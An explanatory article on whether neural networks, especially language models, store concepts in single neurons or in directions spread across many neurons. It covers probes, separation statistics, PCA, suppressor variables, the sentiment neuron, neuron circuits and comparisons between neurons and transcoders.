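# Single neurons or spread-out directions: where neural networks hold concepts, and what dimensionality reduction does to probes

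## What neurons, directions, probes and principal components are

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list that one layer produces for one input is called an activation vector. Language models work on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then produces one activation vector per token, usually with hundreds or thousands of entries.

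No engineer assigns meanings to those entries. Training adjusts the weights to improve the final output, and the entries take whatever values serve that purpose. Even so, researchers can often recover a recognisable variable from them, such as whether a review is favourable, where a city lies, or whether a statement is true. They disagree about how the layer holds it. One entry may carry most of the variable, as with the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues reported in 2017. A small group of entries may share it. Or it may lie along a direction, a weighted combination that involves much of the layer, and each entry alone may reveal very little. In their 2022 survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi frame the question as how localised or distributed a network's knowledge is, and how redundantly its neurons hold it.

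### Neurons and residual coordinates

"Neuron" has a wide and a narrow sense. Sajjad and colleagues use it for any single entry in the output of any network component, so each layer of BERT-base, an early language model from Google, outputs 768 neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses it only for a value that comes directly out of an elementwise nonlinearity, and calls other entries "units" or "dimensions". An elementwise nonlinearity is a fixed function, whose graph is not a straight line, that the network applies to each number separately. The simplest common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

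The narrow sense is the one to keep, because of how a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, does its arithmetic. A transformer maintains a running vector for each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. First an attention block adds information from earlier tokens. Then a feedforward block, also called an MLP, computes

$$h = g(xW_{\text{in}}), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + hW_{\text{out}}$$

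where $x$ is the residual stream, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices of trained weights, and $g$ is the nonlinearity. The entries of $h$ are neurons. The entries of $x$ are residual coordinates, and no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time.

In a network with no nonlinearity, the function gives no reason to study one coordinate of the intermediate vector rather than another. Ferrando and colleagues use the example $f(x) = xW_1W_2$. If we rotate the intermediate vector with a matrix $O$ and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, the result is $xW_1OO^{-1}W_2$, which is the same output even though the intermediate numbers have changed. A nonlinearity breaks this equivalence. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead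 of (1, 0).

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes "privileged" when something in the architecture singles it out. The paper counts the axes of MLP neurons as privileged, but not those of word embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for each word) or the residual stream. A privileged axis encourages features to line up with it, but the paper stresses that they often don't.

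It is unsettled whether residual coordinates are wholly arbitrary. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) restates the rotation argument for them, which is that rotating the coordinates and adjusting the weight matrices to match leaves the model the same in principle. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical account of why separately trained networks come to resemble each other, likewise predicts special axes in the MLP and attention branches and none in the residual stream. Measurements in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) disagree slightly. The study used 12 language models to test how well single residual coordinates in one model match single coordinates in another. For each coordinate of the target model, the researchers picked the best-correlated partner on some sentences,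 then measured the correlation on others. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it was higher with the original axes in all 12 pairs of models.

So the preference is real, but a gap of 0.02 is little help in reading a concept from one residual coordinate. The best rotation de Varda and colleagues found did far better than the original axes on every comparison. The preference was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training. The researchers suggest that one possible source is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately.

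### Directions

A direction is a list of weights, one per coordinate. Reading a direction means multiplying each coordinate by its weight and adding up the products. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero, so "the concept is in a neuron" is a narrower claim than "the concept is along a direction". Directions with five or fifty nonzero weights lie between a single neuron and a direction that uses every coordinate.

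Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear when the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The classic evidence is that in word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A layer with $n$ coordinates has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network uses such overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons. The overlap causes interference, meaning that one active feature makes several others appear weakly present. Superposition also means that many neurons have to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features. To search for overlapping directions without labels, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation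 vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder uses a similarly sparse code to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the whole layer.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a labelled variable from activation vectors. For example, in *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" and labelled each one true or false. They ran Meta's LLaMA-2 models on the statements and stored the residual stream vector at each statement's final punctuation mark. They then fitted probes to predict the label from the stored vector, keeping the language model's weights frozen.

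A linear probe gives every coordinate a weight, adds up the weighted values and predicts "true" when the sum passes a cut-off. Logistic regression is the usual way to fit the weights. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most k neurons. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can combine coordinates in ways that a weighted sum can't, such as ignoring one coordinate when another is high. A single-neuron readout predicts from one neuron's value, using a cut-off or, when the variable being predicted is a number, a fitted line.

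Researchers score a probe on held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit it, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training statements by coincidence. Choosing a single neuron carries the same risk. The best of ten thousand neurons will look good by luck on the data used to find it, so researchers have to choose the neuron before they use the held-out examples. When de Varda and colleagues compared language models with brain scans, they held out whole passages because neighbouring sentences share content. Marks and Tegmark also tested probes on datasets with different topics and sentence forms, because earlier truth probes had failed on statements containing "not". That failure suggests that the earlier probes had learned something that was only correlated with truth in the training set.

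Three scores recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the readout labels correctly. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on where the cut-off is set. R-squared, used for numerical variables such as latitude, is the share of the variable's variance that the predictions account for, and a readout that always guesses the average gets 0. For example, Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a truth probe by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that reached 94 percent accuracy on test statements, reading from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B after some preprocessing.

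A probe's score needs a baseline for comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews several, including always guessing the most common label and probing a network with randomised weights. Probes on random networks do surprisingly well. Hewitt and Liang also train the probe on shuffled labels, which it can get right only by memorising them, and subtract that score from the real one. The difference tends to be larger for linear probes than for nonlinear ones. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) also warns that large probes, which need more data, may learn the task themselves instead of revealing what the network already encodes.

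### Decodable, localised, used

A readout can help answer three questions about a variable, and much confusion comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

A variable is decodable if any probe can predict it from the activations better than chance. On its own, this is a weak finding. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) illustrate the problem with a phrase from neuroscience, "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the signals in an eye, but nobody would conclude that the eye recognises objects. Success is more informative if the probe can only take weighted sums, since the next layer also begins by taking weighted sums. Ivanova and colleagues warn that this is only a proxy, because most steps between layers also involve nonlinear operations.

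A variable is localised if one neuron or a few can predict it almost as accurately as the whole layer. Testing this requires comparing their accuracies, because the accuracy of a full linear probe alone doesn't show how few neurons would be enough.

A probe can only suggest where to look for a variable the model uses. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention such as ablation, which means removing a neuron or direction, often by setting it to zero, and checking whether the model's output changes. Belinkov describes two intervention studies with different results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that removing an easily decoded property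 could do little harm to the model's performance. Ablation also has limits. Sajjad and colleagues point out that finding a group of neurons that matters jointly would require testing every combination, which is computationally infeasible, so all practical methods approximate. Ivanova and colleagues note that even if damage to an early layer harms the output, the processing that needed the information may happen several layers later.

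### How far a readout separates two classes

The difference between decodable and localised can be stated exactly with a little algebra. Suppose a variable has two values, such as true and false, and we record many activation vectors for each. Let $d$ be the average vector for true statements minus the average for false ones, so $d_i$ is the shift in neuron $i$'s average activation. Let $W$ be the within-class covariance matrix. Among statements with the same label, its diagonal entry $W_{ii}$ is the variance of neuron $i$, and its other entries measure how pairs of neurons vary together.

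The separation $D$ is the distance between the two class means along a readout, in units of the spread within each class. For one neuron,

$$D_i^2 = \frac{d_i^2}{W_{ii}}.$$

For a linear readout with weights $w$, the shift is $w^\top d$ and the variance is $w^\top W w$, so $D^2 = (w^\top d)^2 / (w^\top W w)$. The weights $w = W^{-1}d$ make this as large as possible, and then

$$D^2 = d^\top W^{-1} d.$$

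This maximum is at least as large as the value for any single neuron, because reading one neuron is one of the possible choices of $w$.

*High-dimensional Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Cai and Zhang, 2018) relates the separation $D$ to accuracy. If the two classes are equally common and each follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the same covariance, the best possible rule is linear and its accuracy is $\Phi(D/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below $z$. The formula uses $D/2$ because the cut-off is halfway between the means, $D/2$ spreads from each. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) gives a more general formula that covers any linear rule. For a single neuron with the halfway cut-off, the accuracy is $\Phi(D_i/2)$. A separation of 0 means 50 percent accuracy, 1 means 69 percent, 2 means 84 percent and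 4 means 98 percent.

Real activations fit these assumptions only loosely. ReLU neurons, for example, often output exactly zero. But *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves without assuming bell curves that when the class means are equal, no linear probe can improve on a constant guess under any convex loss, a family of error measures that includes the one logistic regression minimises. The converse also holds. A nonlinear probe may still succeed when the means are equal, for example if one class is more spread out than the other.

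### A hundred weak neurons

Suppose 100 neurons each shift by 0.4 standard deviations between the classes and their noise is independent. Each neuron alone has $D^2 = 0.16$ and gives 58 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. Squared separations add when noise is independent, a property that *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* relies on when pooling recordings from biological neurons. Together, the 100 neurons have $D^2 = 16$, so $D = 4$ and the accuracy is 98 percent.

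| Neurons pooled | Separation $D$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 58% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 66% |
| 25 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 98% |

In a second hypothetical layer, one neuron shifts by 4 standard deviations and the other 99 do not shift. A linear probe on this layer also scores 98 percent, because the two layers are rotations of each other and rotation leaves $d^\top W^{-1}d$ unchanged. The layers differ only in readouts tied to particular neurons. Deleting the strong neuron lowers accuracy to 50 percent, while deleting any one of the hundred weak neurons in the first layer lowers it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

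The high pooled accuracy in this example depends on the neurons' noise being independent. If every pair of the weak neurons had a noise correlation of 0.1, pooled accuracy would fall from 98 to 73 percent, because averaging cannot remove noise that all the neurons share. Adding more neurons of the same kind would barely help, since accuracy levels off at about 74 percent.

### A neuron that only cancels noise

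Shared noise can also improve a readout. Suppose neuron A shifts by 1 standard deviation between the classes, and neuron B doesn't shift but has noise that correlates at 0.9 with A's. Alone, A gives 69 percent accuracy and B gives 50 percent. The best linear readout is A minus 0.9 times B. Because B doesn't shift, subtracting it leaves the shift at 1 while cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.19. The separation rises to $1/\sqrt{0.19}$, about 2.3, and accuracy rises to 87 percent.

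Statisticians call a variable like B a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but a good model will still include age to correct for how normal blood pressure changes with it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in general, if A and B have noise spreads $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, their best weights are in the ratio 1 to $-cs_1/s_2$. When B's spread is small, its weight can be much larger than A's.

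This is a problem for methods that rank neurons by their weight in a linear probe, a common family described by Sajjad and colleagues. In this example, B would rank almost level with A while carrying no information about the label by itself. Low weights can mislead too. If B shifted by 0.9 instead, its best weight would be exactly zero, although B alone would reach 67 percent accuracy. A safer measure of what a neuron carries is its own shift, $d_i$, relative to its spread. Multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix recovers the shifts, since $W W^{-1}d = d$, and Wilming and colleagues confirm that a correction of this kind gives the suppressor a score of zero. None of these measures shows whether the model uses B. The model's next layer might perform the same subtraction, in which case deleting B would damage the output.

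There are therefore two directions to compare: $d$, along which the class averages differ, and $W^{-1}d$, which gives the most accurate readout. Marks and Tegmark compared them for the concept of truth. They argue that logistic regression tilts away from $d$ to avoid interference from other features. Probes built directly on $d$ worked about as well on new datasets as logistic regression did, and pushing activations along $d$ had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true than pushing them along the logistic regression direction.

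### Principal component analysis

So far we have treated $d$ and $W$ as known, but in practice researchers estimate them from examples. For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, $W$ has more than eight million distinct entries. Cai and Zhang note that when there are fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated matrix has no inverse and the standard formula fails. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings, and *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy* shows how unreliable estimates of $D^2$ become when there are few trials. One remedy is to penalise large weights while fitting the probe. Another is to reduce the vectors to fewer coordinates before fitting it.

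Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to shorten activation vectors. It subtracts the average vector and finds the direction along which the activations vary most, called the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on, up to the number of coordinates. Keeping all the components only rotates the axes, so the best linear readout is as good as before. To shorten the vectors, researchers keep the first 50 components, say, and drop the rest. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can drop a concept that changes the activations only a little. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports that the direction of a model's own next-token prediction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variation, close to a right angle. Marks and Tegmark found that the top two components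 separated true statements from false ones in datasets built to vary in little besides truth. But when they took the vector from a statement's last word instead of its closing punctuation, the top components sometimes tracked the word, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

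## The case that single neurons carry concepts

The best linear readout works equally well however we rotate a layer's axes, and PCA replaces the original axes. Researchers who study single neurons think the original axes are worth keeping, partly because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. They also point to what people have found by looking at neurons one by one, from object detectors in image classifiers to neurons that help a language model choose between "has" and "have".

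### Why the neuron axes might be special

Rotating a vector before ReLU and rotating it back afterwards can change the result. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out exactly which changes of axes are harmless. They looked for every invertible matrix $A$ that has a partner $B$ such that

$$g(Ax) = B\,g(x) \quad \text{for all } x,$$

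where $x$ is the vector just before the nonlinearity $g$. When a partner exists, the next layer's weights can undo $B$ and the network's output stays the same. With ReLU, $A$ can only reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number. Doubling a neuron before ReLU, for example, is the same as doubling it afterwards. None of these operations mixes two neurons, so a ReLU layer has one preferred set of axes whatever its weights are.

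To check this, Godfrey and colleagues took a small trained image classifier, transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. The classifier lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

This shows that a network's arithmetic sets the neuron axes apart from other directions, but not that training places anything on them. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested whether it does, using small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct it. Bird designed nonlinearities that act along axes other than the usual coordinates. After training, the activation vectors clustered around whichever axes the nonlinearity acted on, not the usual coordinates. Untrained networks did not show this clustering. The networks were tiny (one had a 24-number vector), but the experiment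 isolates the cause well.

The argument from the nonlinearity does not extend to the residual stream, yet a few residual coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it. The models learned just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the residual stream. The researchers concluded that transformers don't need special residual coordinates, and tentatively attributed the extreme values to the Adam training algorithm. The single-neuron view is therefore mainly a claim about MLP neurons.

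If neuron axes matter, we might expect separately trained networks to end up with the same neurons. The evidence is mixed. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that networks can't use an arbitrary rotation of their neurons, but also that neurons don't line up across networks that start from different random weights. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports alignment above chance across a range of architectures. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another. When they could only reorder and rescale neurons at the join, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. When they could use any linear map, it barely fell. So two networks seem to share some neurons but not others. This is compatible with the single-neuron view, since each network could represent the same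 concepts in different neurons.

### Object detectors in image networks

The first strong examples came from vision. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained networks only to recognise scenes, but found neurons that detected objects.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) made this kind of observation measurable. A neuron in an image network produces a map of activations across the picture. The researchers compared the places where a neuron was in the top 0.5 percent of its activations with the pixels that people had labelled as lamp, wheel, grass and so on. The score was the area where the two overlapped divided by the total area they covered. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04, which is a low bar. Human raters also checked the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early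 image classifier, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels for interpretable neurons, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people.

In their most important experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether neurons look meaningful only because people look at them, when concepts might appear along most other directions too. They randomly rotated the axes of the 256 neurons in that AlexNet layer and ran the same search along the new axes. They found detectors for 80 percent fewer distinct concepts, although the rotation had removed no information.

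Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50, a later image classifier. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable neurons when a ReLU acted on the layer's output. When they removed that ReLU and retrained the network, the layer had far fewer interpretable neurons even before rotation, and rotation did not change the number. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity causes concepts to align with single neurons, at least in image networks.

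*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a scene classifier, matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. Airplane detectors appeared because airplanes help to identify airfields and hangars, even though the training labels never mentioned airplanes. Some of these neurons also affect the output. In their teaching overview *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) report that removing a single "snow" neuron lowered the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent.

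### The sentiment neuron

The best-known case in language is a neuron that tracks whether a review is favourable. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. It was a multiplicative LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and updates a memory of 4,096 numbers. It was trained only to predict the next byte, and the reviews had no sentiment labels.

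The researchers then froze the network and used labelled reviews to fit a logistic regression probe to its 4,096 neurons. They added an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the probe's weights and drives most of them to zero. The penalty helped a great deal when labels were scarce, which suggested that few neurons mattered. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the team noticed the probe used surprisingly few neurons, then found one that was highly predictive by itself.

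On IMDB film reviews, the neuron's values formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this single neuron classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly. A linear probe on all 4,096 neurons reached 92.88 percent. A strong method trained directly on labelled reviews scored 91.87 percent, and the best published result at the time was 94.09 percent.

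The neuron also works as a running estimate of sentiment. In OpenAI's example, a reviewer complains that nearly all of something "got lost in the film". The neuron's value drops after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, though "in the film" expresses no sentiment. Changing the neuron's value also changes what the network writes. The network generated favourable reviews when Radford and colleagues held the neuron at 1, and unfavourable ones with an occasional kind sentence when they held it at −1.

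Radford and colleagues concluded from the gap of 0.58 percentage points that almost everything the network retained about sentiment was in one number. OpenAI also suggested that such neurons are a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next. The first conclusion needs care because the gap measures only how much the other 4,095 neurons add to this one. They could still carry plenty of information about sentiment on their own, a possibility that a later re-analysis of the network examined.

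The second conclusion rested on one network trained only on product reviews, where sentiment was constantly useful for predicting the next character. Radford and colleagues had picked the training text to resemble their test, and they report that the network did worse on text less like the training text. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold, and ended slightly below that of a linear classifier that counted short phrases.

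Researchers later found similar neurons in other networks. Feucht and Bau describe a Spider-Man neuron in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and single neurons in language models that respond to contexts such as Python code. But polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, were also common, and many researchers came to think that neurons were the wrong unit. They turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, whose learned dictionaries were supposed to separate those concepts.

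### A circuit for verbs

In 2026, two groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. One group, Arora, Wu and colleagues, studied subject-verb agreement in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They looked for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons, that accounts for this preference.

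They estimated each neuron's influence from 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, kept the most influential neurons as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. To test faithfulness, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. To test completeness, they set only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should eliminate the preference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 came close to a perfect score on both tests. These totals count a neuron separately at each word position. Because the tests leave the attention blocks running, the circuit covers only the MLP's part of the computation.

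Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse for two reasons. The first was that researchers had usually taken the MLP's output, $hW_{\text{out}}$, after the output matrix had mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations $h$ instead, their circuits became about 100 times smaller. This fits the argument from the nonlinearity, which acts on $h$ and not on $hW_{\text{out}}$.

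The other reason was how researchers estimated influence. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps between its values on the two paired sentences and averages how sensitive the output is along the way. Its estimates are noisy in deep networks, so Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model at their current values while it traces influence backwards. They ran the tests on the unmodified model. With both changes, neuron circuits were as small and as faithful as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Neurons also did well in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

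The circuit uses two hundred neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's MLP neurons but still far more than one. Some have a clear role, such as neuron 4140 in layer 17, which takes high values on plural nouns in several languages. The roles of others are less clear. One neuron in layer 19 takes negative values on plural subjects in English, while its positive values correspond less cleanly to plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

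### Steering one neuron

Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that handle separate steps of a chain of reasoning. They wrote 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For this question, their method picked out 257 influential neurons. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital".

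They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor and observed how the model's answer changed. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way, but the "state" group did not change it.

An automatic description had already linked one neuron from the "say a capital" group, in layer 23, to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By scaling this neuron alone, the researchers could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in a majority of the 50 questions. Unlike a probe's score, this result shows that the neuron helps select the kind of answer, but it does not show that the neuron stores which city is the capital of which state.

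Addition gave a similar result. The researchers scored each neuron's influence on the answers to 10,000 sums of numbers below 100. For each possible last digit, they found a neuron whose influence alone separated sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUC of at least 0.9, after reversing the order of the scores where necessary.

These case studies relied partly on human judgement. The researchers chose the 23 neurons, and they excluded 12 others by hand because those were active on every dataset and at many positions. They also acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The approach has spread nonetheless, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a more recent model.

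### Preparing neurons for a fair comparison

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked what a transcoder offers that the neurons do not already provide. They first had to make the two comparable, because neurons in current language models behave differently from ReLU neurons. Most current models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

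$$h_i = g(p_i)\,u_i, \qquad p_i = x \cdot w_i^{\text{gate}}, \qquad u_i = x \cdot w_i^{\text{up}}.$$

For large positive inputs, $g(p_i)$ is close to $p_i$, so a strongly active neuron computes roughly the product $p_i u_i$. We can rewrite that product as

$$p_i u_i = \tfrac{1}{4}(p_i + u_i)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(p_i - u_i)^2.$$

The neuron therefore takes large positive values when the residual stream lies along the sum of its two weight vectors, and large negative values when it lies along their difference. These two directions can correspond to different concepts, as with the neuron for English plurals above, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features, one for each sign.

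Gated neurons are also rarely exactly zero, whereas a transcoder uses only a few features per token. The researchers therefore used top-k thresholding, which keeps the k strongest activations in a layer for each token, with k typically 32, 64 or 128, and sets the rest to zero. A fixed cut-off would not work across layers because activations in the Qwen 3 models grow about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones.

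### Neurons against transcoders

The first comparison was sparse probing on 113 yes-or-no tasks, on topics such as sentiment, toxicity and the language of a text. For each task, the researchers ranked features by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, and fitted a probe to the top one. Neurons had a higher mean AUC than transcoder features in all eight comparisons, each using a different transcoder for a model from the Gemma, Qwen or Llama family. The transcoders should have had an advantage, because they have many more features to choose from. Mean AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.86 for one neuron and from 0.76 to 0.85 for one transcoder feature. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.011, and largest for Gemma 2 2B, at 0.071.

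The lead of neurons over transcoder features shrinks when probes can use more of them. In a run with neurons split by sign, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.883 against 0.843 for one transcoder feature, and sixteen neurons scored 0.925 against 0.911 for sixteen features. All these scores are a little high because the researchers used test results to choose the best layer for each task, but they did this for both neurons and transcoder features.

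Their second finding explains why the two are so close: many transcoder features are copies of neurons. A transcoder feature has an encoder, the direction it reads from, and a decoder, the direction it writes to. Shabalin and Piotrowski call it a "neuron feature" if both directions closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) In Google's Gemma 3 models, two-thirds of the way through the layers, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for most of its activity:

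| Gemma 3 model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The share of the dictionary rises partly because larger models have more neurons, while these dictionaries all have about 262,000 features.

Neuron features also become more common with depth. At the stricter cut-off of 0.7, they made up 22 percent of active features in the first half of Gemma 3 4B and 53 percent in the second half. The share rose in 11 of the 13 transcoders and fell in those for Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. The researchers suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

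We should expect some transcoder features to copy neurons, because the MLP output that a transcoder imitates is a sum of contributions from neurons. So the overlap is better evidence that neurons are real units of the layer's computation than that each one stands for a human concept. But the other features seem to contribute surprisingly little. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well a transcoder matches the way the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and the remaining features scored about 0.05.

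The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, to see which features appeared in both. In transcoders that kept a fixed number of features per token, with dictionaries of 32,000 features, 9,800 features recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. The result was different for transcoders that gave each feature its own activation threshold. About 67,000 features recurred, but the dictionary contained only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features were something else. The researchers leave open what those features are.

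### Clean at the top, mixed below

The evidence that single neurons carry concepts is strongest at their highest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten text excerpts that activated one feature and ten that activated another, and asked which feature a new excerpt belonged to. When the excerpts came from each feature's highest activations, the judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When they came from the whole range of activations, its accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons than for transcoder features. A neuron may have a clear meaning at high activations and respond to several other things at lower ones.

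When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons become active in layer 22, rather than one dedicated to red. Some transcoder features at that layer combine two to four neurons and respond to red much more cleanly than any of the individual neurons.

Two-word phrases exposed a more serious problem with interpreting high probing scores. The researchers collected 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, a probe had to distinguish it from text with only one of its words in the relevant place. Neurons reached a mean AUC of 0.988. That figure probably reflects using several neurons per phrase or the best layer for each phrase, since single neurons averaged between 0.85 and 0.96 in any given layer, while groups of eight averaged 0.98 or more.

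Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked at the ordinary web text that most strongly activated the best single neuron for each of the 1,500 phrases. That text contained the phrase in 0.0 percent of cases for Gemma 3 4B and 0.6 percent for Qwen 3 4B. For transcoder features, the figures were 75.6 and 21.7 percent, although a differently trained transcoder for Qwen scored only 2.6 percent with a similar AUC.

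A neuron can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a phrase occurs once in every 100,000 tokens, and a neuron exceeds some threshold on every occurrence and on 1 percent of all other tokens. A probe that compares the phrase with a sample of other text will score an AUC of at least 0.99. But other text will push the neuron over the threshold about 1,000 times as often as the phrase does. The phrase can therefore be decoded from the neuron, even though someone reading through the text that activates the neuron would almost never see it.

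## The case that concepts are directions spread across many neurons

A neuron that responds to a particular phrase and also to a thousand unrelated contexts is hard to explain if each concept has its own neuron. Researchers in a second tradition would expect such neurons, because they think a network holds each concept as a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. A pattern need not line up with any one neuron.

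### From patterns to directions

The idea predates language models by decades. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986) contrasted local representations, in which one unit stands for one entity, with distributed representations, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps to represent many entities.

Hinton and colleagues emphasised that distributed patterns help a network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If each animal has its own unit, learning changes only the chimpanzee unit's connections, and the network's predictions about gorillas stay the same. If the two animals have overlapping patterns, the same change also affects its predictions about gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, it will weaken the connections from the units that all apes share,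 and the liking for onions will stay tied to the units that distinguish chimpanzees. The drawback is interference, because learning one fact can also disturb unrelated facts when their patterns overlap. Hinton and colleagues expected distributed patterns only within modules, with separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures.

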